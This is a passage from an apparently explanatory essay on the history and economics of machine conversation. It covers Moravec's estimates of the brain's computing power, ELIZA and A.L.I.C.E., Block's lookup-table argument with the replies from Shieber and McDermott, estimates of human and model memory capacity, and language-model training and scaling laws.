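Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Most of its power came from 480 chips that could only play chess, as its designer explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could effectively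 apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate.

A later experiment shows that this check is weak evidence. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a report from 2020, estimates that the modern chess program Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's level on 68 MIPS, which a desktop computer of 1994 could deliver. If Stockfish had come first, the same reasoning would have put Kasparov's efficiency below one millionth. The 68 MIPS figure is approximate, because the experimenter limited how many positions the program could examine on a modern computer and converted the result to older machines. But by this estimate, Stockfish needs only about 1/44,000 of the computing power that Moravec attributed to Deep Blue. In chess, at least, McCarthy was right that much slower computers would be enough if people knew how to program them. However, nobody had written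 such a program by 1994, and the people who eventually did developed it on much faster computers.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg suggested that Moravec's estimate of 10⁸ MIPS might be ten or a hundred times too low. But one of his arguments implies that the estimate is too high. He proposed comparing the brain and retina by number of nerve cells instead of volume, and by his count the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by those numbers gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ MIPS.

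Sandberg's other calculation does support a higher figure. He divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 10⁸ columns of roughly a hundred nerve cells. He assumed each column was connected to one percent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. If each connection carries a hundred signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the brain needs 10¹⁰ MIPS. Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor way to measure useful computation. He also preferred volume to cell count as a measure, since one cell with many synapses may do the work of fifty with few. He admitted that the retina is not typical and that his figure could be wrong in either direction.

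Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ MIPS, depending on the method. Moravec believed that computers were doubling in speed every year. At that rate, they would take about thirteen years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers had become vastly faster since 1960 without becoming noticeably more intelligent, which seems to count against Moravec. His answer was that researchers in artificial intelligence had not been using the faster computers. The power available to their programs stayed near 1 MIPS for thirty years, because the money they could spend on each machine shrank as quickly as computing became cheaper. His paper and *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of a book he was writing, give these examples:

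| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990 computer prices could fall no further, so researchers began to benefit from faster chips. They had 10 million instructions per second (MIPS) by 1993 and over 100 MIPS by 1997. In those years programs began to read printed text and recognise speech. Robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, were driving across the country.

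Chess comes closest to a controlled test of whether computers were too slow. Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines throughout the thirty lean years, and the programs improved steadily, from beginner's level in 1956 to Kasparov's level in 1997, as the number of moves they could examine grew ten-million-fold. This is good evidence that computing power was the bottleneck in chess, at least with the methods then in use.

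The other successes are harder to interpret. Text-reading programs on 10 MIPS computers relied on people to describe the shapes of letters, while those on 100 MIPS computers could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech program that Carnegie Mellon researchers demonstrated in 1992, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers paid in pizza and ice cream. Faster computers made it possible to learn from all these examples, but people also had to collect them.

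### The exchange with Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson, who would defend Cyc ten years later, put two objections to Moravec in March 1998. One concerned whose computer limits progress. If it is the typical researcher's, funders could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it is the fastest computer available to anyone in the field, Moravec needed to show that nobody had had more than 1 MIPS, but Hanson believed that some researchers had used large parallel computers before 1990.

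Hanson's other objection was to the choice of examples. Many researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought computing power was the limit in those fields. They had instead chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew, and they attributed slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge they would have to encode. Hanson argued that if they were right about their own fields, there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help.

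Moravec replied to the first objection with some history. McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need more power, and the field could never have afforded supercomputers anyway. A few laboratories did have a parallel computer called the Connection Machine, with 4,096 small processors. Moravec had spent part of 1992 trying to run his robot's mapping program on one. He tried half a dozen arrangements but never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk. If 99 percent of research sites had given their machines to the other 1 percent, the sites receiving them would have had a hundred times more power, an advantage of about seven years. He thought the political fallout would have cost the field 90 percent of its funding.

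He replied to the second objection that McCarthy and like-minded researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to achieve intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human intuition is unconscious and requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes.

Hanson was not satisfied. He argued that even with 90 percent less funding, the remaining 1 percent of researchers would each have ten times as much money as before, so by Moravec's logic progress would still speed up. He asked whether Moravec would endorse such a plan, and whether he accepted that faster computers might not speed up the work of acquiring those terabytes of knowledge.

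Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, for example if a few researchers suddenly got computers that could perform 100 trillion operations per second. Under the conditions of 1998, though, he still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI". He added that Microsoft or another company might speed up the work somewhat by giving its researchers far more computing power. He never directly answered the question about the terabytes, but he acknowledged that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering, which he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for.

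Hanson's second objection matters most for conversation, because reading letters and finding edges take far less knowledge of the world than answering any question someone might ask. Moravec mentioned that machines had begun to translate languages, but he offered no series of language programs that improved with computing power as chess programs had. He did not deny that knowledge was necessary, so the two men disagreed mainly about what was holding up progress at the time.

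That April, the Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch made the related objection that speed was only one necessary condition. He argued that a machine also needs the right structure, which is fairly simple for chess, harder for the board game Go and harder still for everyday thinking. The Fifth Generation project, a Japanese programme of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it achieved little. Duch listed Cyc's attempt to collect common sense among the problems that speed might not solve.

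Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, whereas he estimated that computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This is a reasonable argument that scale is necessary, which Duch had not disputed, but it does not show that scale is enough. Moravec himself mentioned in a 1976 essay that elephants have brains about six times the size of a human's.

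### Fewer researchers, faster computers

In response to Hanson's questions, Moravec set out his view as a small model. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a computer with its support. In the first year that sum buys 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. A machine with human abilities needs 10⁸ MIPS, a million times more, or about twenty doublings. He therefore expected a thousand researchers, each with a standard computer, to succeed in year 20.

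Now suppose that the hardware budget stays at $100 million a year but there are fewer researchers to share it. Each time the number of researchers halves, the rest get computers twice as powerful, and sufficient power arrives a year sooner. Moravec worked out the first three columns below, and multiplying the first by the third gives the last:

| Researchers | Computing budget for each | Enough power in year | Total researcher-years |
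|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 140 |

With ten researchers instead of a thousand, the hardware is ready six years sooner, but the ten have to make all the necessary discoveries with less than a hundredth of the labour. Moravec did not believe they could because, he wrote, many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

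Hanson called this the start of a model. It gives the date when the hardware will be fast enough, but not when anybody will know what to do with it. For that, Hanson wanted a production function, which is economists' term for a formula relating outputs to inputs. Here it would give the rate of successful experiments for any number of researchers and any computer speed. With such a formula and the number of successes required, one could calculate the best plan. He pointed out that without some penalty for using many people at once, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, and then hire millions of researchers that day.

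Suppose that N researchers, each with a computer of speed M, make discoveries at a rate proportional to Nᵃ × Mᵇ. With a fixed hardware budget, M is proportional to 1/N, so the rate is proportional to Nᵃ⁻ᵇ. Dismissing researchers then speeds up discovery if b is larger than a and slows it down if a is larger. Neither man had measurements of a or b. Moravec's account of the years from 1960 to 1990 suggests that a is small, because he thought the field made no real progress even though the number of researchers grew while their computers got no faster. But missing knowledge could also explain the slow progress, so we can't tell from those years which explanation is right.

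### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 10⁸ MIPS before 2030, and he expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, 10⁸ MIPS is 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists Nvidia's V100, a processor with about that speed, at roughly $10,000. Nvidia's more recent RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, is at least as fast and costs less than $2,500, according to Epoch AI. The speed therefore arrived on schedule, at no more than two and a half times Moravec's price even without adjusting for inflation, which makes this forecast much better than his failed one for 1986.

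Moravec expected general-purpose computers to become fast enough, but the chips that did were graphics processors, which reach their full speed only when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who took part in the 1998 discussion, had questioned Moravec's assumption. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps but thought the advantage might not last.

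Moravec's memory forecast has been much less accurate. The largest models that Epoch AI counts as fitting on an RTX 5090 have 40 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 40,000 megabytes, or 1/2,500 of the 100 million megabytes Moravec called for alongside 10⁸ MIPS.

The target of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is also still uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than thirty experts for the charity Open Philanthropy, found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. Moravec's figure is towards the low end of the plausible range. But Carlsmith gave less weight to scaling up from the retina than to estimates based on how nerve cells work, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

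Moravec extended a curve of computer prices to forecast the decade in which the hardware would be available. Language models did start to converse well in that decade, but his method could predict only the hardware, and his date would have been just as accurate if nobody had written a program that could hold a conversation.

Moravec's figure of 10⁸ MIPS is also for a machine that already has its abilities. He knew that learning would take more computing power, and imagined factories in which computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful would train programs for robots. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, like the one estimated earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would take more than 3,000 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and about three years on one of these factory computers.

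Conversation also doesn't seem to require a fixed amount of hardware. Epoch AI found that models that run on a single RTX 5090 match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests. It warns that developers often tune small models to those tests, so the real lag may be longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. That is much faster than the yearly halving in Moravec's model, and the paper attributes it to competition and better methods as well as better hardware. McCarthy would have expected something like this, since a task needs less computation once people find a better way to do it. But he expected the improvement to come from understanding how intelligence works, and in 2007 he still thought programs did not understand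 language well enough to learn much by reading.

Some people now hold McCarthy's view about current hardware. In a discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author claims that a thousand graphics processors are roughly enough to run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network, and that the limit is knowledge of the right algorithms. Moravec had told Hanson that a machine would also need terabytes of accumulated knowledge, but he did not predict when machines would have it.

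## How much must be stored, and can stored answers replace computation?

Moravec thought humanlike intuition would take terabytes of accumulated knowledge, thousands of times the 10⁹ bits Turing had allowed for the imitation game. A memory of either size could hold facts from which the machine works out its replies, or the replies themselves. A program that holds replies needs very little computing power, because it only has to find the right entry. Several of the best-known conversation programs before language models worked largely this way.

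### Replies from keywords

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote for an IBM computer of the time. It scans what the user has typed for keywords and keeps the one with the highest rank. Each keyword comes with patterns for taking a sentence apart and rules for assembling a reply from the pieces. One pattern fits any sentence in which "you" comes somewhere before "me":

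(any words) YOU (any words) ME → WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I (third part) YOU

ELIZA splits "It seems that you hate me" into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It drops the first part and uses the third in its reply, "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat "tickle" or "owe" the same way, because the rule doesn't depend on the verb's meaning.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user types that a boyfriend made them come, and ELIZA replies, "Your boyfriend made you come here". When the user mentions their mother, it replies with a request to hear more about the family. Later the user types only "Bullies", for which the program has no keyword, and it prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend having made them come. ELIZA produced this seemingly insightful question by reusing part of an earlier sentence, which it had saved for inputs without a keyword.

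Weizenbaum gave the program the part of a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Users therefore supplied the missing knowledge themselves. An interrogator in Turing's game has no reason to do the same. One of Weizenbaum's example rules replaces "I am" with "How long have you been" and keeps whatever follows, so an interrogator who types "I am 43" would get "How long have you been 43".

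### A few common openings

Richard Wallace, who began work on the program A.L.I.C.E. in 1995, kept ELIZA's approach but wrote far more replies. Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* gives the total as about 41,000 pairs of a pattern and a reply, compared with about 200 in ELIZA. Some pairs only simplify the input, changing "Do you know who Socrates is" to "Who is Socrates", so that one stored answer serves many wordings. More than 500 volunteers contributed to the project. A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most humanlike program, in 2000 and 2001. In 2001, one of the ten judges ranked it above one of the two human participants.

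Wallace argued that such a simple method could work because people say surprisingly few different things. When he ranked the inputs from A.L.I.C.E.'s users by frequency, they roughly followed *Zipf's law*, by which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. English words follow the same law. The linguist Charles Yang (2013) found that in a collection of about a million words, with about 50,000 different ones, the 130 most common made up half of the text. Wallace and his volunteers could therefore read the program's logs, find the most frequent inputs that had no specific reply, and write replies to those first.

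Wallace also reported that about 2,000 words accounted for 95 percent of the first words that users typed, and that on average fewer than two different words followed each first word. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a first word that occurs once in the logs can have only one successor there, whatever else people might have typed after it, and many such words will lower the average. In a 2005 discussion on the blog Grand Text Auto, Wallace agreed that what people type depends on the program's personality, and gave "Who is Dr Richard Wallace" as one of A.L.I.C.E.'s most frequent inputs. He maintained that thousands of others were common to all such programs.

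### Why coverage stalls

Zipf's law also explains why the method runs out. If people can type a million different things and the law holds exactly, the share of inputs that have a stored reply grows like this:

| Replies written, most common inputs first | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in work adds another 16 percentage points. On average, one of the first hundred replies covers about 20,000 times as many inputs as one of the last 900,000. The real situation is worse, because people can always type something new. Wallace acknowledged that a "significant percentage" of inputs matched nothing specific. A.L.I.C.E. answered these with a random question, such as "What's your favorite movie?", to steer the user back to subjects it had replies for.

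A program is also more likely to reach a gap in its stored replies as a conversation gets longer. If it has a good reply to 95 percent of inputs, and each input is independent of the others, it will reply well to ten in a row only about 60 percent of the time. A judge who looks for gaps will find one sooner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questions that were not very subtle exposed every program entered for the Loebner Prize over a decade.

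Replies that depend on earlier parts of the conversation are harder to handle. Wallace thought casual conversation mostly does not need them, since people at parties often answer only the last remark. A.L.I.C.E. could use its own previous utterance to interpret a user's "yes", and it could save a few items such as the user's name or the current topic. But if the right reply depends on the last two inputs, and each can be any of 41,000, the program needs about 1.7 billion entries. If the reply depends on the last three, the program needs about 70 trillion.

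### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores all of these entries. Its makers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a first message, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, chooses one and types its next line. After each later message, the machine chooses again from the conversations that match everything said so far.

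This machine handles rare inputs and earlier turns perfectly, because its list includes them all. It would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the list had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the machine produces it, which a conversation alone can't establish.

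The size of the list is easy to estimate. Two hundred words of English are about 1,100 characters. Claude Shannon's experiments on how well people can guess the next letter suggest that each character carries about one bit of surprise, so a text of 1,100 characters is roughly as unpredictable as 1,100 tosses of a coin:

2¹¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³³¹ likely texts of 200 words

We need to count only the judge's words, because the makers can choose one reply to each message in advance. If the judge types 200 words over the whole conversation, the makers must prepare for about 10³³¹ cases. Common openings helped Wallace, but they don't lower this number, because the figure of one bit already accounts for how predictable English is. If all sequences of letters and spaces were equally likely, there would be more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ cases. If judges were twice as predictable as Shannon's texts, a list of a given size would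 cover only twice as many of the judge's words.

### How long could a memorising machine last?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compared the size of such a list with the size of the universe. Physicists do not expect anything smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres to be able to store information. If every cube of that width held one bit, a cubic metre would hold 10¹⁰⁵ bits and the accessible universe about 10¹⁸⁴, which Shieber rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. He then calculated how long a text has to be before there are more such texts than bits:

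log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 bits ≈ 670 characters ≈ 140 words

At a normal speaking rate, that takes less than a minute. If only the judge's words count and the judge does half the talking, it takes less than two minutes.

Block had considered this kind of objection and answered that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so the list could fit inside something the size of a head. Shieber replied that a more recent principle of physics limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely matter divides. By that principle the universe holds only about 10¹²⁰ bits, and the machine would run out of stored replies after about 80 words. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be only about 800 words. A second calculation, in Shieber's *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines* (2014), used physical limits on communicating information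 as well as storing it. According to the summary in his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that calculation allows no memorising machine to last more than a few seconds.

A short list might still happen to contain the conversations a particular judge tries, so Shieber added a statistical argument. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of questions, and judges pick k sequences at random. The chance that it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of those k sequences is less than e^(−k/16). With 100 sequences, that is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. Instead of choosing at random, real judges can react to earlier answers and look for weaknesses, which usually makes the test harder.

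The same arithmetic applies to machines people can build. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at 16 bits each come to about 2.6 × 10¹³ bits. If all of them stored a list in Block's style, with only one bit for each reply, the list could cover about 45 characters from the judge, or eight words. If a model of this size can hold a sensible conversation for a page on subjects the judge chooses, it can't be looking up whole conversations. It may have memorised many phrases and facts, but it must combine them by computation.

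Shieber granted that Block's machine is logically possible and argued only that nobody needs to worry about encountering one. He did not claim to have proved that whatever passes a Turing test is intelligent.

### McDermott's reply

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, attacked the other half of Block's argument, the claim that the machine would be unintelligent. McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale University, first insisted that the table be complete. Programmers are tempted to shrink it with small tricks, such as a place to store the judge's name, so that one set of replies works for Pradeep, Fred and Michio. But someone who adds enough of them is writing an ordinary conversation program, with all the research problems that involves.

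McDermott also estimated that a judge who may type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, has about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages, and that a table covering an hour of fifty exchanges would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (Multiplying 367 by fifty gives an exponent of 18,350, but the difference doesn't affect any conclusion.) His figure is much larger than Shieber's method would give because he counted nearly every permitted string of words, including unlikely ones.

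He then asked where the entries would come from. If actors made them up, the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay. Block had compared his machine to a two-way radio but thought the difference important, since the people who fill the table never hear the judge's questions. McDermott did not accept that a longer delay changes anything. He proposed another way to make the table, which starts from a program that converses intelligently by computing its replies:

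1. Limit the conversation to an hour and each message to a fixed length, so that the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. The program repeats one cycle, in which it reads a message, updates what it knows and replies. Write out every repetition separately, as software that prepares programs for a computer often does with short loops to make them faster.
3. For every possible message at every point, work out the reply in advance and keep only an instruction of the form "if the judge has typed this, answer that".

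The result is Block's table. Each step is mechanical and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. McDermott could see no step at which the program would stop being intelligent, so he concluded that if the original program has mental states, the table has them too.

The third step of the argument has a weakness. Working out every reply in advance means running the intelligent program on every possible conversation and recording the results. McDermott rejected the actors' table as a recording of their thinking, and one could likewise call this table a recording of the program's thinking. Even if no single step removes the intelligence, all of them together might, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

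The computing power needed doesn't depend on which of them is right about intelligence. Somebody or something has to compose the replies, and a complete table needs replies for some 10³³¹ cases, though the judge will use only one path through the table. A program that computes its replies composes them only for the questions it gets. Stored answers can save computation where the same question comes up often, as Wallace found, but they can't replace it in an open conversation.

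Computation cannot replace all stored knowledge either, because it can only derive what follows from the facts a machine already has. Other facts have to come from observation, or from someone who observed them. Cyc could work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, but it could not infer her name from general facts. McDermott noticed a similar problem with his table. If filling it takes thousands of years, the finished machine will contain nothing about the news, or about any change in the language, since the work began.

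### How much does a person know?

A machine that has to store facts rather than conversations may need fairly little storage. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) used memory experiments to estimate how much people store. One approach compared how well people could fill in missing words in a text they had read with how well others could guess the words without having read it. The difference, converted to bits and divided by the reading time, is the rate at which readers stored new information. Experiments with pictures and other material gave similar rates of about one or two bits a second.

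Seventy years contain about 1.5 billion waking seconds, so a lifetime at this rate comes to 1.5 to 3 billion bits before any forgetting. Landauer also allowed for forgetting and made separate estimates from what people need to remember to do various tasks. His results all lay around 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), which happens to be Turing's figure for the imitation game.

Landauer's estimate is a tiny fraction of Moravec's 100 million megabytes, but Landauer counted what people showed in tests that they had learned, while Moravec counted the synapses where a brain might store something. Landauer suggested that the brain may need a lot of spare capacity to find and combine memories as flexibly as it does. His count also leaves out any information present at birth and probably much of the information used in skills such as riding a bicycle.

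Landauer's rate is another reason to doubt Lenat's figure of 10⁹ things for a six-year-old, since at two bits a second the child would have stored only a fifth of a bit for each. An assertion that mentions three of the 100,000 concepts Cyc had in 1995 takes about 50 bits, so 30 million assertions would take 1.5 billion bits, slightly more than Landauer's estimate for an adult. This crude count ignores repetition, but it suggests that Cyc's problem was not simply a shortage of bits. Cyc may have stored the wrong information or been unable to use what it stored.

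Language takes up only a small part of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, added up what an adult speaker of English has to have learned:

| What a speaker has learned | Best estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| The sound patterns of 40,000 words | 400,000 |
| The meanings of those words | 12,000,000 |
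| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 700 |

Word meanings account for most of the information, at about 300 bits a word. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi treated a meaning as a point in a multidimensional space, and calculated how precisely a learner must locate it to tell the word apart from similar ones. The result depends heavily on the number of dimensions and the fineness of the distinctions, so their totals range from under one million bits to more than 40 million. Even the highest is only about 4 percent of Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits. If both estimates are roughly right, nearly everything a person remembers is knowledge of something other than the language, as Bar-Hillel would have expected.

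### How much can a model hold?

Researchers have measured how much language models can store by training them on text that contains an exactly known amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, wrote short biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's date and city of birth, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. These choices, plus one bit for the person's sex, come to 47.6 bits per person. The researchers trained models of many sizes on such biographies and calculated from the models' prediction errors how much of this information they had stored. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, largely regardless of their size and shape. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

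Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on sequences of tokens chosen at random. These sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers increased the amount of random text, the total memorised grew until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised this only slightly.

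The two results differ mainly because the experiments count different things. The random-text experiment counts every bit, and the model has nothing to learn except the text. The biography experiment counts only the facts, though the model must also learn how the sentences work and which details belong to which name. Repetition also matters, as the drop from 2 bits to 1 shows. The 2-bit figure is more relevant for a model that has to use facts, but it is optimistic for facts that are rare in the training text.

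At that rate, Landauer's estimate needs a surprisingly small model:

10⁹ bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter = 5 × 10⁸ parameters

Stored at 16 bits each, these 500 million parameters take up one gigabyte, which fits on a phone. If each parameter held 3.6 bits of information instead of 2, 280 million would be enough, and if each held only 1 bit, a billion would be needed. At 2 bits per parameter, six million would hold everything on Mollica and Piantadosi's list. If the 2-bit rule extends to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model could store about 3,000 times as much as Landauer's adult remembers.

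### Room for the facts is not enough

A model with 500 million parameters still does not converse like a person, partly because its training fills it with different knowledge. By the measure of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, 10⁹ bits can hold the details of 21 million strangers, and the model has to see each stranger's details a thousand times. A person remembers friends, places, past conversations and how ordinary objects behave, and often needs to hear something only once. A model trained on text from the internet has to divide its capacity among a range of subjects that no single person knows, along with advertisements and lists of numbers. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, making seven eighths of the training text useless reduced the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of about twenty, for facts that appeared only 100 times. Marking the useful texts with the name of their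 source recovered much of the loss.

Storage capacity also doesn't measure a model's ability to make inferences. A model can store that a toy box is large and a writing pen is small and still fail to combine these facts when it reads Bar-Hillel's sentence. A model of this size performs about a billion operations per token, and within that limit it has to find the relevant facts, relate them to everything said earlier and choose a word. It can do more by writing out intermediate steps, but this uses more computing power. Landauer's estimate leaves out this work because his subjects already had brains that could do it.

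A person's 10⁹ bits therefore set a rough minimum for storage, and storage of that size has been cheap for decades. Getting the right facts into a model in a form it can use is more expensive. Developers have done this by training models on enormous amounts of text, which takes an enormous amount of computation.

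## What happened when computing power was spent on reading?

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI finished in 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about 5,000 years to get through that much text. OpenAI's engineers used their computing power to train the model on one task, repeatedly predicting the next token. They did not enter facts by hand, as Cyc's ontologists had, or write replies, as Wallace's volunteers had.

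### How predicting a word teaches a fact

Consider the sentence "She left a glass of ice cubes in the sun all afternoon, and when she came back it was full of water." During training, the model has to predict the last word from everything before it. The more it has picked up from earlier text, the less surprising "water" is. The probabilities in this table are only illustrative:

| What the model has picked up so far | Probability of "water" | Surprise |
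|---|---|---|
| Nothing (100,000 tokens equally likely) | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| How common each word is | 1 in 4,000 | 12 bits |
| That a noun usually follows "full of" | 1 in 500 | 9 bits |
| That glasses hold drinks | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |
| That ice melts in the sun | 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits |

After each prediction, the training program works out for every parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made "water" more probable, and moves it a little in that direction. A model could predict "water" in this sentence just by associating it with "ice" and "glass". But it would also predict "water" if the woman had left the glass in the freezer, where the right word is "ice". To get both endings right, the model needs something that functions as knowledge of when ice melts.

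Memorising the sentence would also lower the surprise, but only if the same sentence came up again. Adjustments that capture melting also improve predictions about snowmen, ice cream and frozen ponds, so they accumulate over many texts. A model can therefore learn even facts that hardly anybody writes down. However, a model learns to predict whatever people tend to write, so if most texts on a subject repeat a myth, its best prediction is the myth.

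### From continuing text to answering people

This training produces a program that continues documents. If a user types only "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because such questions often come in lists. Users of early models got around this by first typing a few questions with their answers, which made an answer the most likely continuation.

Developers now add further stages of training, starting with conversations in which people wrote good replies. The model is trained to predict those replies token by token. Then it writes several replies to the same message, and people choose the best. A second model learns from these choices which replies people prefer, and the training program adjusts the language model to make such replies more probable. More recently, developers have also set tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics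 problems, and rewarded the model for correct answers.

The extra stages matter a great deal for conversation. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to replies from GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. But a model can learn few facts from people's choices. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, a limit Turing had noticed for rewards and punishments, so 100,000 choices carry at most 12.5 kilobytes.

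### More parameters or more text?

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. According to an influential 2020 analysis, developers with ten times more computing power should make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Models grew quickly afterwards, but most of the largest were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

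Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The earlier researchers had estimated the results of short training runs partly from long runs that were still in progress. A long run is still making large adjustments at that point, so its error is higher than that of a run planned to be short and trained on the same amount of text.

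One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods was to fit a *scaling law*, a formula that gives a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of text:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the prediction error, in nats per token (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).
- N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody's next word is completely predictable.
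- A and a determine how much error the model's limited size adds.
- B and b determine how much error the limited amount of text adds.

The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | a | B | b |
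|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit (2022) | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Corrected fit (2024) | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods gave about 20. The constants' margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of the lead researchers confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made it stop too early. With the corrected constants, the formula also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice did not change.

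Even the corrected numbers can depend on how the fitting is done. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one and keeps the best result. The original grid had 4,500 combinations, and the researchers had chosen its limits by rule of thumb.

### When size is the limit and when text is

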